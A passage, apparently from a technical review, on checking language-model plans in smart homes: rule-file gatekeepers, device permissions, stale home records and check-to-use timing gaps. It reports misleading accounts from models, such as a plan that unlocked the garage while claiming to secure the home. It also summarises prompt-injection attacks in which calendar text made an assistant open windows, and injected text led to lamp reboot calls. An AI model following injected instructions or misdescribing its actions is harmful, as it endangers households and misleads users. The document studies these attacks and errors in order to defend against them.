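| Correct values in the model's output | 72.05% | 78.46% |
| Correct outcome after the gatekeeper | 80.77% | 82.05% |
| Commands in which the gatekeeper blocked something | 7.69% | 9.23% |
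| Time from the end of the command to the device update | 1.98 s | 2.71 s |

The scores before and after the gatekeeper use different answer keys, so they can't be read as results without and with it. Hewitt scored the model's output against what the user had asked for, and the final outcome against those same answers with everything the gatekeeper's rules forbid removed. For example, when one user asked for the air conditioning at 95, the model wrote 95, which matched the request, but the correct final outcome was no change.

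She did not run the assistant with the gatekeeper switched off, so we can't tell from these figures how much the gatekeeper improved the success rate. We also can't use them to detect a bad rule. If the rule file wrongly forbids a value, the rule removes it from both the answer key and the plan, so the false rejection counts as a success.

Her list of what the gatekeeper blocked is more informative. She classified its interventions in 35 of the larger model's commands (the 9.23% in the table corresponds to 36). Sixteen involved a value that wasn't among the options, 12 an invented attribute, five a number out of range and two an invented device. So 21 of the 35 were errors in values, which a cascade that ignores parameters would not have checked.

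That share depends partly on how a system writes its steps. For example, when one user asked to lock the bay window, the model set the window's state to "locked", but the rule file allows only "open" and "closed". This is a wrong value in Hewitt's format, but in Jin and colleagues' format locking would be a function, so the capability check would catch it.

It is safer for the gatekeeper to reject a whole step when one of its parameters fails than to approve some changes to a device and refuse others. Hewitt presents partial approval as an advantage, but one of her own examples suggests the risk. A user asked for the smart speaker to pause when the home record listed it as off. The model's plan set the speaker to on, with its usual volume, channel and music, and added an invented attribute called "pause". If the gatekeeper removes only the invented attribute, it turns on a speaker that the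 user wanted silent.

### Correcting a value instead of refusing it

Hewitt acknowledges that strict rules will sometimes block a legitimate command, and suggests that the gatekeeper could repair small errors. She counts the blocked window command as a success in her results, but later cites it as an example of a minor wording error that could be repaired. Repairing it would be a mistake, because closing a window doesn't lock it, and the user would go to bed believing that the window was secure.

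Another of her suggestions is clipping, which moves an out-of-range number to the nearest accepted one. In the example home, clipping would turn the request for 900 °C into 220 °C, so a nonsensical step would still heat the oven. This is forced grounding applied to numbers. Clipping a request for 110% lamp brightness does trivial damage, so a builder could allow clipping for particular functions, but it shouldn't be the default.

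The verifier can, however, safely make conversions that can't change the meaning, such as reading the text "70" as the number 70. Brightness appears as text in the examples in one of Hewitt's prompts, so a verifier that refused such values would reject steps that follow the prompt exactly.

Her gatekeeper doesn't check who is asking. She leaves that to future work and suggests recognising the speaker's voice or asking for confirmation on a watch before a sensitive action such as disabling the security system.

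### Units and permissions in the Device Context Protocol

Permission is a central part of the Device Context Protocol (DCP), which connects language models to devices with very small processors. As Yang (2026), in *Device Context Protocol*, describes it, a program called the Bridge runs on a host computer and does the verifier's work. Each device has a *manifest*, a file that lists its functions and their limits. An example lamp has a function for setting the brightness, which takes a level from 0 to 100 percent and a fade time in milliseconds. To use it, the caller needs a permission named "lamp.write". Reading the brightness requires only "lamp.read". (DCP calls these permissions capabilities.)

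The Bridge rejects unknown functions and parameters, and fills in a missing parameter if the manifest gives a default. This works for the lamp's fade time, where the default of 0 means an immediate change. A default temperature would be dangerous for an oven, because a step without a temperature should fail rather than heat the oven to a preset value. The Bridge can check a value's range only if the manifest specifies one. The example manifest gives no range for fade time, so a fade of three weeks would pass.

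Yang makes the unit part of a parameter's type and says that this eliminates a class of unit errors because the Bridge shows the unit to the model. But in the protocol's specification, also titled *Device Context Protocol*, the unit is only a free-form label, which software may show to the model but doesn't have to. The call contains only a number, so the Bridge has no unit to compare with the manifest.

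Showing the unit to the planner will probably prevent some mistakes, but the verifier can catch the rest only when the number is outside the allowed range. A thermostat limited to 5–30 °C rejects 72, which was probably Fahrenheit, but the oven accepts 200 even if the planner meant Fahrenheit. The air-conditioning command in Hewitt's test is ambiguous for the same reason. Her file caps the temperature at 35 °C, which is exactly 95 °F. Requiring the planner to write the unit into the step, as the oven's rule file does, at least lets the verifier check the unit.

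A wrong type in the manifest can disable a function altogether. In *v0.3.1*, the release notes for the protocol's software, WaylandYang (2026) describes a function that plays a tone. The manifest declared its duration as a type that the Bridge sends as a decimal number, but the device expected a whole number. Every call failed with the error code for an out-of-range value, which could mislead someone into looking for a mistake in the range.

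The Bridge controls permissions by issuing *tokens*. Each token contains a list of permissions, an expiry time and the name of the session. The Bridge signs it with a secret key so that nobody without the key can add to the list. *DCP — Device Context Protocol* (2026), the page for the protocol's Python package, gives an example of a token that allows reading from and writing to a lamp for one hour. The Bridge checks the token on every call.

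As Yang notes, these tokens don't limit parameters or the number of calls, so a token can't restrict a child to 18–22 °C while letting adults use the thermostat's full range. A token also belongs to a session with the model, not to the person speaking. The devices accept any command that reaches them without checking tokens, so the protection fails if another program can send commands on the same line.

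Yang calls the permission mandatory for every function, but the specification marks the permission field as optional. To be safe, the verifier should reject the call if a manifest leaves the field out, as the oven code above does.

DCP also has a *dry run*, in which a command is marked as a trial and the device replies with the predicted result without changing anything. A lock could reply that it would go from locked to unlocked, and the system could show this to the user before sending the real command. Even a correct prediction doesn't establish that anyone wanted the door unlocked, though, and the device's maker has to program the prediction. The Bridge encourages a dry run before irreversible actions but doesn't require one.

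A cap on risk is a cruder alternative to a list of permissions. *HACP* (Sun, 2026), a draft protocol for language models that control hardware, gives every function a risk level from 0 to 3. Physical actuation is level 2, and anything irreversible or critical to safety is level 3. By default, a session can use functions up to level 2. One number per function is easy to maintain, but it doesn't depend on the value passed to the function, so setting the oven to 50 °C would have the same risk level as setting it to 220 °C.

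### A test with 675 calls to a lamp

Yang tested DCP's rules on a smart lamp with three functions: setting the brightness, setting a text label and rebooting. Five language models each received 60 prompts meant to provoke bad calls, with each prompt given three times. The prompts fell into six categories: values out of range, confused units, wrong types, unknown functions, functions without permission, and *prompt injection*, in which text from an outside source is disguised as an instruction to the model. The models produced 675 readable calls, and the Bridge accepted or refused each one according to its rules. Prompts that led to no call don't count, so the results are shares of the calls made, not of all attempts.

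The rules refused only 11% of the calls in the out-of-range category and 6% in the unit category. The rates were low because the models had already corrected most of the values, not because the range check failed. When a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, the models mostly sent 100, a valid value.

That correction is sensible for a lamp, but it clips the requested value before the verifier sees the step. If a planner did the same with the oven, it would change a request for 900 °C to 220 °C, and the step would pass every check. To catch this, the system would have to compare the step with the user's original request.

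The permission check rejected all 138 calls to reboot the lamp. Any correct implementation should score 100%, because it only has to look for the permission's name in a list, and the session's token didn't contain that name. The more interesting result is that the models made so many unauthorized calls. If the token had included the permission, the Bridge would have let all of them through.

Prompt injection led to 160 calls, and the rules rejected 125 of them, or 78%. In seven calls, the model followed the injected instruction to call the reboot function, and the permission check rejected them all. In the other 153, the model copied the injected text into the lamp's label. Limits on the label's length and characters stopped 118 of these, and the other 35 passed.

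Injected text in a lamp's label does no physical harm, but if the system copies labels into the home record, the planner will read that text again with every later request. WaylandYang's example rule for the label allows up to 64 characters and only letters, digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks. A short sentence of ordinary words meets both limits, which is probably how some of the 35 texts got through. Where a device needs only a few labels, a list of options is much safer than free text.

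The example rule also allows longer text than some devices accept. The specification limits text in the device's software to 23 bytes, so a 40-character label could pass the Bridge and still fail on the lamp.

Yang added the text limits because of the first run of this experiment, which used 295 calls from two models. DCP had no way to restrict text in that run and refused 30% of the injection calls. With the limits added, it refused 50% of the injection calls in the same set. The 78% comes from the later set of 675 calls, which includes three more models, but by then Yang had seen the kind of text that the limits needed to stop. A test on new attacks written by someone else might well give a lower figure.

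The protocol's author ran this test on one lamp and included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The refusals show that the rules work as written on these calls, but they give little evidence of how often such calls would come up in a household or how many good commands the rules would refuse.

The results don't depend on DCP in particular. Yang checked the same calls against a well-written description in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web interfaces, and it rejected the same shares. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools, rejected none of the 138 reboot calls and two of the 160 injection calls. MCP also lets developers set limits on numbers and text, so part of that difference comes from how much the test's MCP descriptions specified.

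Yang argues that DCP's advantage is its small software, which fits on chips far too small for an OpenAPI server. But the Bridge does its checks on the host computer. A home with a central hub could run an ordinary schema checker there, add a permission check, and get much the same protection without changing the devices.

### How long the checks take

Yang measured the round-trip time for a command sent over a USB cable to a small processor board. The median was 15.60 milliseconds over 1,000 calls with DCP's checks, and 15.59 milliseconds on the same board with a simpler message format and no checks. Individual runs varied by about 0.4 milliseconds, so the difference is far too small to matter.

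The two set-ups differed in their message format as well as in their checks, so comparing them doesn't show how much time the checks alone add. Running the Bridge and a simulated device inside one computer, with no cable between them, gives a better estimate. A complete call and reply then took 0.02 milliseconds, so nearly all of the 15.6 milliseconds went on the connection and the computer's scheduling.

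The language model takes far longer than either. Hewitt's assistant needed two to three seconds per command, including a second of silence that it waited for in case the user had more to say. She doesn't time the gatekeeper separately, but its table lookups are simple, like the Bridge's. A builder can add a dozen such rules to every function without the household noticing a delay, as long as the rules and the home record are already in memory.

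## Keeping the record of rooms and devices correct

The checks are fast because the record of the home is kept in memory, but that record can become outdated when the home changes. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but their plans for future work don't address it. Their HomeBench tests couldn't have exposed it, because a simulated home has no real counterpart that could differ from its description.

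### Where the record comes from

Much of the record comes from the devices. When someone adds a device, the hub (the computer that connects the home's devices) finds it on the network, reads its list of functions and stores them in a registry. The Matter standard gives this list a fixed structure. A device has endpoints, an endpoint has clusters, and a cluster has commands and attributes (values such as the current fan speed). *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this structure in a simulated home, where an air conditioner has clusters for power, fan and thermostat, and one for basic facts such as the maker's name.

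None of these clusters contains the room. A person has to enter that, and usually chooses the device's name too. In a system with a hand-written rule file, a person enters the functions as well. Each part of the record can go wrong in its own way:

| Change in the example home | Effect on the verifier |
|---|---|
| Someone carries the dehumidifier from the bedroom to the kitchen | It refuses steps for the kitchen, and passes steps for the bedroom that run the device in the kitchen |
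| Someone renames the living room "lounge" in the hub, but the verifier has an older copy | It refuses every step for the lounge |
| Someone unplugs the living-room lamp | It passes steps that do nothing |
| A firmware update adds a grill function to the oven | It refuses steps that use the grill |
| A firmware update removes remote heating from the oven | It passes steps that the oven will reject |

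The hub can correct its record of a device's functions by rereading the device's structure after each update, and it can detect an unplugged lamp by contacting the lamp regularly. Renaming causes no problem if the planner and the verifier read the same copy of the record. A moved dehumidifier is harder to detect because it stays on the same network, so the hub receives no sign that it has moved.

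Smart plugs are even harder to record correctly. If someone uses the plug named "reading lamp" for a fan heater, a request to turn on the lamp will start the heater. Querying the plug again won't correct the record, because the plug itself hasn't changed.

### Missing entries and stale entries

If an entry is missing from the record, the verifier rejects a valid step, and the user notices at once. This is usually only a nuisance, though a refusal to turn off a new heater could be dangerous. To avoid false rejections, the verifier can fetch a new copy of the record after a failed lookup and repeat the check once before refusing. This delays only the steps that fail the first check.

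The verifier gives no warning when an entry is stale, because the step passes. If the household has got rid of the oven, the command fails when it runs, and the system can then refresh the record. If the dehumidifier has moved, the command succeeds in the wrong room, so refreshing after failures won't catch the error. The household therefore also needs a routine for correcting rooms, such as a prompt to confirm a device's room whenever the device reconnects after losing power, although that prompt will be unnecessary most of the time.

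Permissions can also go stale. If the parents withdraw the tablet's right to use the oven, a verifier using an old copy of the permissions will still let the tablet heat it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, warns of the same problem with stored records whose permission has been revoked. It reports that agents frequently act on obsolete memories and that hardly any systems have a separate stage for checking records before relying on them. The survey covers mostly software agents, but a verifier with a cached list of permissions has the same weakness.

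### The gap between check and use

A record can be right during the check and wrong a moment later. The three basic checks pass the step that locks the front door without testing whether the door is closed. Suppose the household adds a door sensor and a rule that the lock may extend its bolt only when the door is closed. The rule can still fail:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The user asks to lock the door. The system copies the home record, which lists the door as closed. |
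| 1.4 s | A child opens the door. |
| 2.0 s | The planner returns the step. The verifier looks up the door in the copy and passes the step. |
| 2.1 s | The lock extends its bolt with the door open. |

The lock then reports that its bolt is out, so the user has no reason to suspect that the door is open.

Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) problem. Most of the delay in the example comes from the planner, and two seconds is about what Hewitt measured for a whole command. Slower models lengthen the delay. In SimuHome, GPT-4.1 took an average of 23 seconds to handle a request to control a named device, and GPT-5.1 took 79 seconds. Those times include several rounds of observing and acting, so the gap before any one action was shorter. However, a system that takes one snapshot at the start would rely on it for the whole period.

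Research on this problem in language-model agents is recent and mostly about software. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on it. In the earlier one, *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office, banking and travel tasks and found that 56 contained a step that relied on something an earlier step had read. They labelled these by hand as possible vulnerabilities but did not test them with attacks.

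Their most useful defence combined reading and acting into one tool, with no model call in between. This cut the gap between the two from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting the user's prompt only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. All their defences together reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. That 12% seems inconsistent with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may include only the cases that their automatic detector flagged, since the detector found just 14% of the vulnerable plans.

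In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) triggered the problem in ten agents that operate web browsers. One test told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, then raised the price from $500 to $700 after the agent had looked. All ten agents bought the ticket anyway. Some agents addressed buttons by identifier instead of screen position, which protected them when the page layout shifted but not when the price changed. Similarly, an identifier in a home directs a command to the right lock but doesn't ensure that the door is still closed.

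A learned judge adds to the delay. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines systems in which a language model approves each action before it runs. In five test environments, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher, the right verdict on some actions changed before they ran. All four language models tested as judges gave some approvals that were no longer valid when the action ran. Table lookups avoid that delay, but they don't help if the table dates from before the planner started.

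### Narrowing the gap

The simplest remedy is to read the relevant state again just before each step. Reading it once per plan isn't enough, partly because the plan's own earlier steps can change the state. Jiang and colleagues built a version of this check for one of their browser agents, which recorded every relevant change to the page while the model was planning and stopped the action if it found any. The attack had succeeded in all 14 test cases, but it never succeeded in ten runs of each case once the check was added. A warning in the prompt made no difference. The check took less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds.

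In a home, this requires an extra exchange with a device. The exchange took about 16 milliseconds on Yang's wired test board, but a wireless sensor may need longer, and a battery-powered one may be asleep. If it is asleep, the hub can return only the last value it received, which is no better than the record.

Version numbers avoid some repeated checks. The hub increases a counter whenever a state changes, the verifier stores the counter with its verdict, and the code that sends the command reruns the check if the counter has changed. Each state needs its own counter, because with a shared one, a small change in the bedroom's temperature would delay a command to the front door. Jiang and colleagues' monitor has a similar weakness, since a harmless change such as a refreshed advertisement can cause a needless pause. Counters also don't reflect changes that haven't been reported to the hub.

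An expiry time limits how long a reading or a verdict remains valid. A door reading might remain valid for one second and a room assignment for several months. If the time is too short, the verifier refuses good steps, and if it is too long, the verifier can rely on outdated information. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) combines these methods for industrial machines. Each decision has a version number, a freshness window and a deadline, and the system checks the decision again when it releases the command.

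Programs can also lock a device, which means reserving it so that no other program can change it. This works best when programs make all the changes. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, describe a layer for cloud computing that checks each proposed action against the current state and adds a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. Their guarantees assume that every change goes through that layer. A home can't meet this condition, because a child can open a door by hand. A program that crashes while holding a lock can also leave the device unusable until the lock expires.

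The gap between check and action nearly disappears if the device does the check itself. Jiang and colleagues propose that an agent send a precondition with its action, and that the browser carry out the action only if the precondition still holds. Industrial controllers already work this way, checking the state they manage in the same cycle that executes the command. A lock with a built-in door sensor could do the same, but the household would have to buy one.

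Whichever method it uses, the system should confirm the effect afterwards by reading both the bolt and the door. This can't undo a mistake, but it lets the system tell the user that the door is open. The reading must not come too early. In one SimuHome category, GPT-4.1 often dimmed lights over two or three seconds, and the simulator checked the brightness before the dimming had finished. Its success rate rose from 44% to 62% when Seo and colleagues allowed three more seconds.

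### When the state is unknown

The verifier can't get a reading from a sensor with a flat battery, so each rule needs a default. The file below adds conditions on state and omits the permissions and value limits. Ages are in seconds.

```yaml
entrance:
  smart_lock:
    lock:
      requires:
        door_sensor: { value: closed, max_age: 1 }
living_room:
  thermostat:
    set_target_temperature:
      requires:
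        window_sensor: { value: closed, max_age: 600 }
      if_unknown: allow
```

```python
def check_state(rule, read_state):
    for sensor, need in rule.get("requires", {}).items():
        reading = read_state(sensor)
        if reading is None or reading.age > need["max_age"]:
            if rule.get("if_unknown") != "allow":
                return f"{sensor} is unknown"
        elif reading.value != need["value"]:
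            return f"{sensor} is not {need['value']}"
    return "pass"
```

The code refuses a step unless the rule explicitly allows it. The thermostat can run without the sensor because heating a room with an open window wastes some energy. The lock can't operate without the sensor, and the system should tell the user why. Whether a step is harmless depends on the device. Turning off the power is almost always harmless for an oven but not for a freezer.

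Some door sensors transmit only when the door moves, so their last message may be hours old and still correct. A one-second limit on the age of readings would then block every attempt to lock the door. For these sensors, the builder has to accept older readings and rely more on confirmation after the action.

### What SimuHome adds to a fixed snapshot

A benchmark with a fixed snapshot of the home can't test any of this. SimuHome updates its home every tenth of a simulated second. It models 17 types of device and each room's temperature, light, humidity and air quality. Two air conditioners cool a room faster than one, and the room drifts back towards its normal temperature when they stop. Devices also have dependencies. For example, an air conditioner must be on before its fan speed can be set. The planner has to look up rooms and devices with tools, as its prompt doesn't include the whole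 record.

Seo and colleagues gave 18 models 600 tasks, 50 in each of 12 categories. These are some of the success rates for two models from 2025:

| Task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Control a named device now | 84% | 86% |
| Recognise that the named device does not exist | 88% | 92% |
| Control devices at a set time | 50% | 60% |
| Control a device when another one finishes | 46% | 72% |
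| Coordinate devices that each take time to run | 34% | 56% |

Error messages explain part of the difference between immediate and scheduled control. In over 40% of the successful tasks with immediate control, the model had first made an invalid call and then corrected it. The model can't correct scheduled commands this way, because SimuHome confirms that it has stored the schedule but doesn't test the commands in advance, and it returns no error if they fail later. Seo and colleagues chose this design because the home may change before the commands run.

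GPT-4.1 fixed seven of its 85 failed schedules when it could inspect the home every five minutes and correct the schedule. It fixed 52 when the simulator alerted it at the scheduled time that the devices weren't in the intended state.

A verifier should therefore check a scheduled step again when it is due, and report any failure to the planner or the user. The benefit would probably be smaller than in this experiment, because the simulator had access to what the user wanted. A verifier that reads the light's state can detect that the light failed to turn on, but not that the planner chose the wrong hour.

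Seo and colleagues suggest running a plan in the accelerated simulator before running it in the home. They haven't tested this, and the simulation would have to start from the same home record, including any errors. SimuHome itself has no locks, ovens or door sensors, and nobody in it moves a lamp or opens a door by hand. It tests planners against changing states, but its lists of rooms and devices are always right. *SMH-Bench* also scores planners by the changes they cause in a simulated home with up to 135 devices. A real home of that size would have many more entries to keep correct.

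### Enforcement while the action runs

A check made before a command can't detect changes that happen during the action. The child might open the door while the bolt is moving, and an oven may heat for an hour. In *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, posted on the Open Robotics forum, Julio proposes a system that also monitors the action while it runs. Ordinary code first compares each action with the device's declared limits. During the action, an independent layer monitors live sensor readings and intervenes when one crosses a threshold. Neither the language model nor the rest of the system can override this layer. The device's own safety function, such as an emergency stop, remains active underneath.

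In the example home, such a layer could withdraw the bolt as soon as the sensor reported an open door. It would work even if the home record were wrong, because it doesn't use the record.

This proposal comes from a practitioner, Julio, who has run the system on his own wheeled robot, television and robot vacuum but has published no figures. Someone who replied asked how often it interrupts harmless actions, and mentioned that their own safety check fired in about 4% of harmless runs. Julio answered that the sensor layer can misfire only if a sensor reports a hazard that isn't there, for example because of dust or glare. That assumes the thresholds are right, since a temperature limit that is too low would stop the oven even with a perfect sensor. Stopping isn't always safe either. A bolt that halts halfway leaves the door unlocked and unable to close, so the builder has to decide for each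 device what the layer should do when it intervenes.

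## Catching steps that are possible but were not requested

The checks so far compare a step with the home's devices, limits, permissions and current state, but not with what the user asked for.

For this reason the cascade can't stop forced grounding. In the store-room case, the user wanted the store-room dehumidifiers set to 0, and SAGE produced this step:

`study_room.dehumidifiers.set_intensity(0)`

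| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Does the home have a study room? | pass |
| Level 2 | Does the study room have dehumidifiers? | pass |
| Level 3 | Can they have their intensity set? | pass |

The results depend on the study room having such a device. Jin and colleagues don't print the full record for this home, but they call the study room a valid entity and report that SAGE executed the command. A range check wouldn't help, because 0 is an ordinary setting.

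Suppose someone else in the same home asks for the study-room dehumidifiers to be set to 0. A good planner writes the same step, and this time it is correct. A deterministic verifier that receives only the step and the home record must give the same verdict in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Adding more rules about the home can't fix this, because the verifier needs information from the request.

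### Real devices that nobody asked for

Hewitt's tests of language models include two plans that are valid in every field but still wrong. In the first, a user seems to have asked the assistant to guard the home. Qwen2.5's plan turned on the security camera, locked the front door and unlocked the garage door. The accompanying explanation was "Enabled security measures to guard the home."

The home record for that test already listed all three devices in those states, so the plan changed nothing. The user would have gone to bed with the garage unlocked, believing the house was secure. If the garage had been locked, the same plan would have unlocked it.

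In the second case, a user asked to "enable arming in the flat". The model switched on the alarm clock for Saturday at 9:00 and generated a reply saying that this had armed the security system. Hewitt recorded both plans before she added her gatekeeper, but the gatekeeper's rule file allows every value in them. It allows a lock to be locked or unlocked, an alarm clock to be on, and the alarm's day to be Saturday.

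Her error counts suggest that, as models improve, mistakes of this kind persist after invented devices have become rare. She gave each model 390 commands, using a short prompt and her most complex home. The five largest models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, chose a real but wrong device in 48 of their 1,950 responses and invented a device in only two. The 48 include responses to commands for which the home had no suitable device. The true number is probably higher, because her scoring ignored extra devices that a plan changed alongside the right one.

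The problem also occurs with device lists from real installations. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on the device lists of two Home Assistant installations, a household and an office. Thirty-nine of the requests were impossible, often because only the other site had the device. Although the prompt prohibited substituting a different device and required an empty list if nothing matched, the models produced 70 device commands for these requests. Of these, 53 named a device that existed at the site, so checking whether the device existed would have stopped only the other 17.

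Two small models account for at least 60 of these 70 commands. Gemma4 E2B acted on 87.2% of the impossible requests and Qwen3.5 2B on 66.7%. Claude Sonnet 5, the largest model in the test, acted on none. But when the researchers ran it in the live household system, someone asked for the living-room lights to come on when the living-room door opened. The home had no door sensor, and the system switched on every light in the house, using commands that would each have passed a cascade.

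Prompts can reduce substitution, but they may also make the planner refuse more valid requests. Hewitt's short prompt included an instruction to return an empty update if no device was relevant. When she removed it, Gemma3's accuracy fell from 98.46% to 20.77% in a home with only lights, where the right answer to most commands was to do nothing. In her most complex home, removing the instruction raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 77.69% to 83.59%, because the model had been refusing commands it could have carried out.

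### A language model that screens the request

DS-IA covers part of this gap with its first stage, the language model that screens each request. Jin and colleagues define its three labels as follows:

- *Valid*: the home has everything that the request mentions.
- *Invalid*: the request points to devices that don't exist.
- *Mixed*: some parts of the request are possible and others aren't.

With the published prompt, the model instead lists the operations in the request, marks each as valid or not with a reason, and flags whether all are valid. A few lines of code can turn this output into the three labels.

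This stage caught the store-room request because its input included the words "store room" and it found no dehumidifier there. But the stage is a learned judge, so DS-IA as a whole isn't deterministic. Jin and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This makes its answers more repeatable but doesn't make them correct, and a small change of wording can still produce a different label.

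The first stage also checks the request, not the finished plan. Suppose the user asks for the study-room dehumidifier, which exists, and the planner writes a step for the one in the bedroom. The first stage labels the request valid, and the cascade passes the step. The same would probably happen with both of Hewitt's examples. A request to guard the home doesn't mention anything that is missing, so the first stage would label it valid, and the cascade would pass a plan that leaves the garage unlocked.

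A wrong "invalid" label ends the request before any rule runs. If the family asks for the lounge lamp and the model finds no lounge in the snapshot, the system replies that there is no valid device. DS-IA got 50.40% of valid single-action requests right on HomeBench, compared with 66.96% for the same language model with a few examples in its prompt. Jin and colleagues call this a slight loss, though it is about 17 percentage points. They don't report how much of it came from wrong labels and how much from the planner or the cascade.

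Ordinary code can catch some of these mistakes. The screening model could list the room, device and function it classifies as missing, and the code could look them up, including their aliases. If the record has them, the request continues to the planner. This works only for refusals, since a lookup can't detect that a "valid" label was wrong for a request like "guard the home".

### What the first stage added

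Jin and colleagues ran 1,000 HomeBench tasks with and without the first stage:

| | Without the first stage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid single requests rejected | 83.29% | 88.69% |
| Calls to the screening model | 0 | 1,000 |
| Calls to the planner | 1,000 | 819 |
| Tokens used for screening | 0 | 3,262,848 |
| Tokens used for planning | 2,982,070 | 2,554,231 |

In Jin and colleagues' main test, the few-shot baseline rejected 14.07% of invalid single requests and DS-IA rejected 87.04%. They credit the first stage with this jump, but in their ablation it added only about five points, and the rest of the system rejected 83.29% without it. The rest consists of the planner, which is prompted to output an error marker when a device doesn't exist, and presumably the cascade, although the paper doesn't state whether it stayed on in this comparison. They didn't run the system with the first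 stage but without the cascade, so the results don't show how much the rules alone contributed.

The share of invalid requests that got through fell from 16.71% to 11.31%, a reduction of about a third, which is still useful. The remaining ones probably include cases of forced grounding, since a cascade can stop a step that names a missing device but not one that names a substitute.

The planner was called 819 times, so the first stage ended 181 of the 1,000 requests. Invalid requests make up 38.6% of HomeBench, so about 386 of these requests were invalid if the set was representative. In that case, the first stage stopped fewer than half of the invalid requests even if all 181 refusals were correct, and the rest of the system had to handle the others.

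The first stage roughly doubled token use, from 2.98 million to 5.82 million. Jin and colleagues argue that it is still efficient because it adds cheap input tokens and saves expensive generated ones, but this seems doubtful. A planning call used about 3,000 tokens, and most of them must have been the home record and the instructions, because a plan for a single device is only one line. So the saved tokens were mostly cheap input as well. The screening model also has to write a reason for every operation, which may be longer than the plan itself. Of the 1,000 requests, 819 now needed two model calls, so someone making an ordinary request, such as turning on a lamp, waits for both.

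### Instructions hidden in outside text

In the cases above, the planner misunderstood the user. An attacker can exploit the same gap through prompt injection, by getting the planner to propose a valid step that the attacker wants. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Google's Gemini assistants. The attacks began when a user did something ordinary, such as asking about emails, meetings or shared documents. In the physical examples, the assistant opened the user's apartment windows and switched on the boiler. Android Authority (2025) reported that the attackers' text was in a calendar invitation and that Google says it has fixed the specific flaws.

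A cascade would have no reason to reject either action, because the windows exist and can open, and the boiler exists and can heat. Permissions help only when the household never wants the assistant to use the function, as with the reboot function in Yang's lamp test. A household that bought motorised windows for voice control will have granted permission to open them, and the command arrives in the owner's own session.

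DS-IA's first stage wouldn't reliably help either. If it receives only the user's request, a harmless question about the calendar, it has no injected text to detect. If it also receives the calendar entry, the injected text can mislead it just as it misleads the planner.

A rule can instead depend on where the text came from. The code that runs the planner's tools can record when a tool returns an email, a calendar entry or a web page. From then on, the verifier holds every device step in that conversation until the user confirms it. This rule doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack, but it interrupts some legitimate requests, such as turning on the heating early if the first meeting is before nine. The system must also treat anything derived from these sources as outside text, such as a summary of the calendar that it saves to memory and reads the next day.

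### Comparing the plan with the user's words

The verifier can catch substitution by comparing the rooms in the plan with those in the request. The function below needs the user's original words and a list that maps room words to rooms.

```python
import re

def compare_rooms(request, draft, room_words):
    said = {room for word, room in room_words.items()
            if re.search(rf"\b{re.escape(word)}\b", request.lower())}
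    used = {step.room for step in draft}
    return said - used, used - said
```

The first result contains rooms that the user mentioned but the plan omits, and the second contains rooms that the plan uses but the user didn't mention. For SAGE's step, the first contains the store room and the second contains the study room, so the verifier can stop the step and ask the user.

It also works for the request about the bedroom lamp, the kitchen dehumidifier and the front door. Suppose the planner replaces the kitchen dehumidifier with the bedroom one. Checking each step alone would miss this, because the user did say "bedroom", though only about the lamp. Comparing the whole plan with the request shows that no step deals with the kitchen.

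Some details matter here:

- The list needs aliases, such as "lounge" for the living room and "front door" for the entrance. It also needs common rooms that the home lacks, or the function won't notice that someone asked for a cellar.
- If the home has a "bedroom" and a "master bedroom", the code has to match the longer name first.
- The comparison must use the planner's draft, because the cascade removes the failed kitchen step. If the planner writes an error marker of its own, the marker has to include the room.
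- The request must come straight from the speech recogniser or the keyboard. If the planner supplies a copy, it can change the copy to fit its plan.

A similar list for devices would catch the wrong device in the right room. Neither list can do much when the user doesn't name the room or device. *PEC-Home* (2026), a smart-home test of increasingly abbreviated commands, includes the request "Lights on, cool white, please!" from someone who means the bathroom, and the function would find no room name in it. The function would also raise a false alarm for "I'm in the kitchen, turn off the bedroom lamp". When there is a mismatch, it is therefore better to ask the user than to refuse outright.

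A model can compare meanings as well as words. *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) replaces the planner with a model that chooses from lists. The model picks a room from the home record, then a device in that room, then one of the device's functions. At each choice, it has the user's request and an extra option, "none". It can't invent a device, and it can refuse when its confidence is low.

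To measure confidence, Trail multiplies the probabilities of the three choices:

*c* = P(room) × P(device) × P(function)

The second and third probabilities depend on the earlier choices. Trail follows the most probable real option even if "none" scores higher, and refuses at the end if *c* is below a threshold. In the kitchen dehumidifier example, with invented numbers, the model might give the kitchen 0.95. The only device there is the oven, so the model might then give "none" 0.95 and the oven 0.05. If it gives "set temperature" 0.40, *c* is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.019, which is below any sensible threshold, so Trail refuses.

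Without the "none" option, the model would have had to choose the oven. On a test with changed homes and changed descriptions, Trail scored 85.3%, compared with 69.8% for a fine-tuned model that wrote commands freely. But the choices and their probabilities still come from a learned model. In Masood and colleagues' example, the user asks to make a room at 21 °C "a bit warmer", and Trail sets the thermostat to 26 °C instead of the expected 22 °C. The thermostat accepts anything from 16 to 30 °C, so a range check would not catch the error.

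### Reading the plan back and asking first

The user knows what the request meant, so the system can state what it is doing and let the user object. Code should produce this statement by filling in a fixed sentence from the checked step. The planner's own explanation isn't safe for this because Hewitt rated 12 of 390 explanations inaccurate, including those for the unlocked garage.

For the request to guard the home, a sentence built from the step would be "The garage door is unlocked," which would alert most users whether or not the plan had changed anything. For the request about arming, users would hear "The alarm clock is on for Saturday at 9:00."

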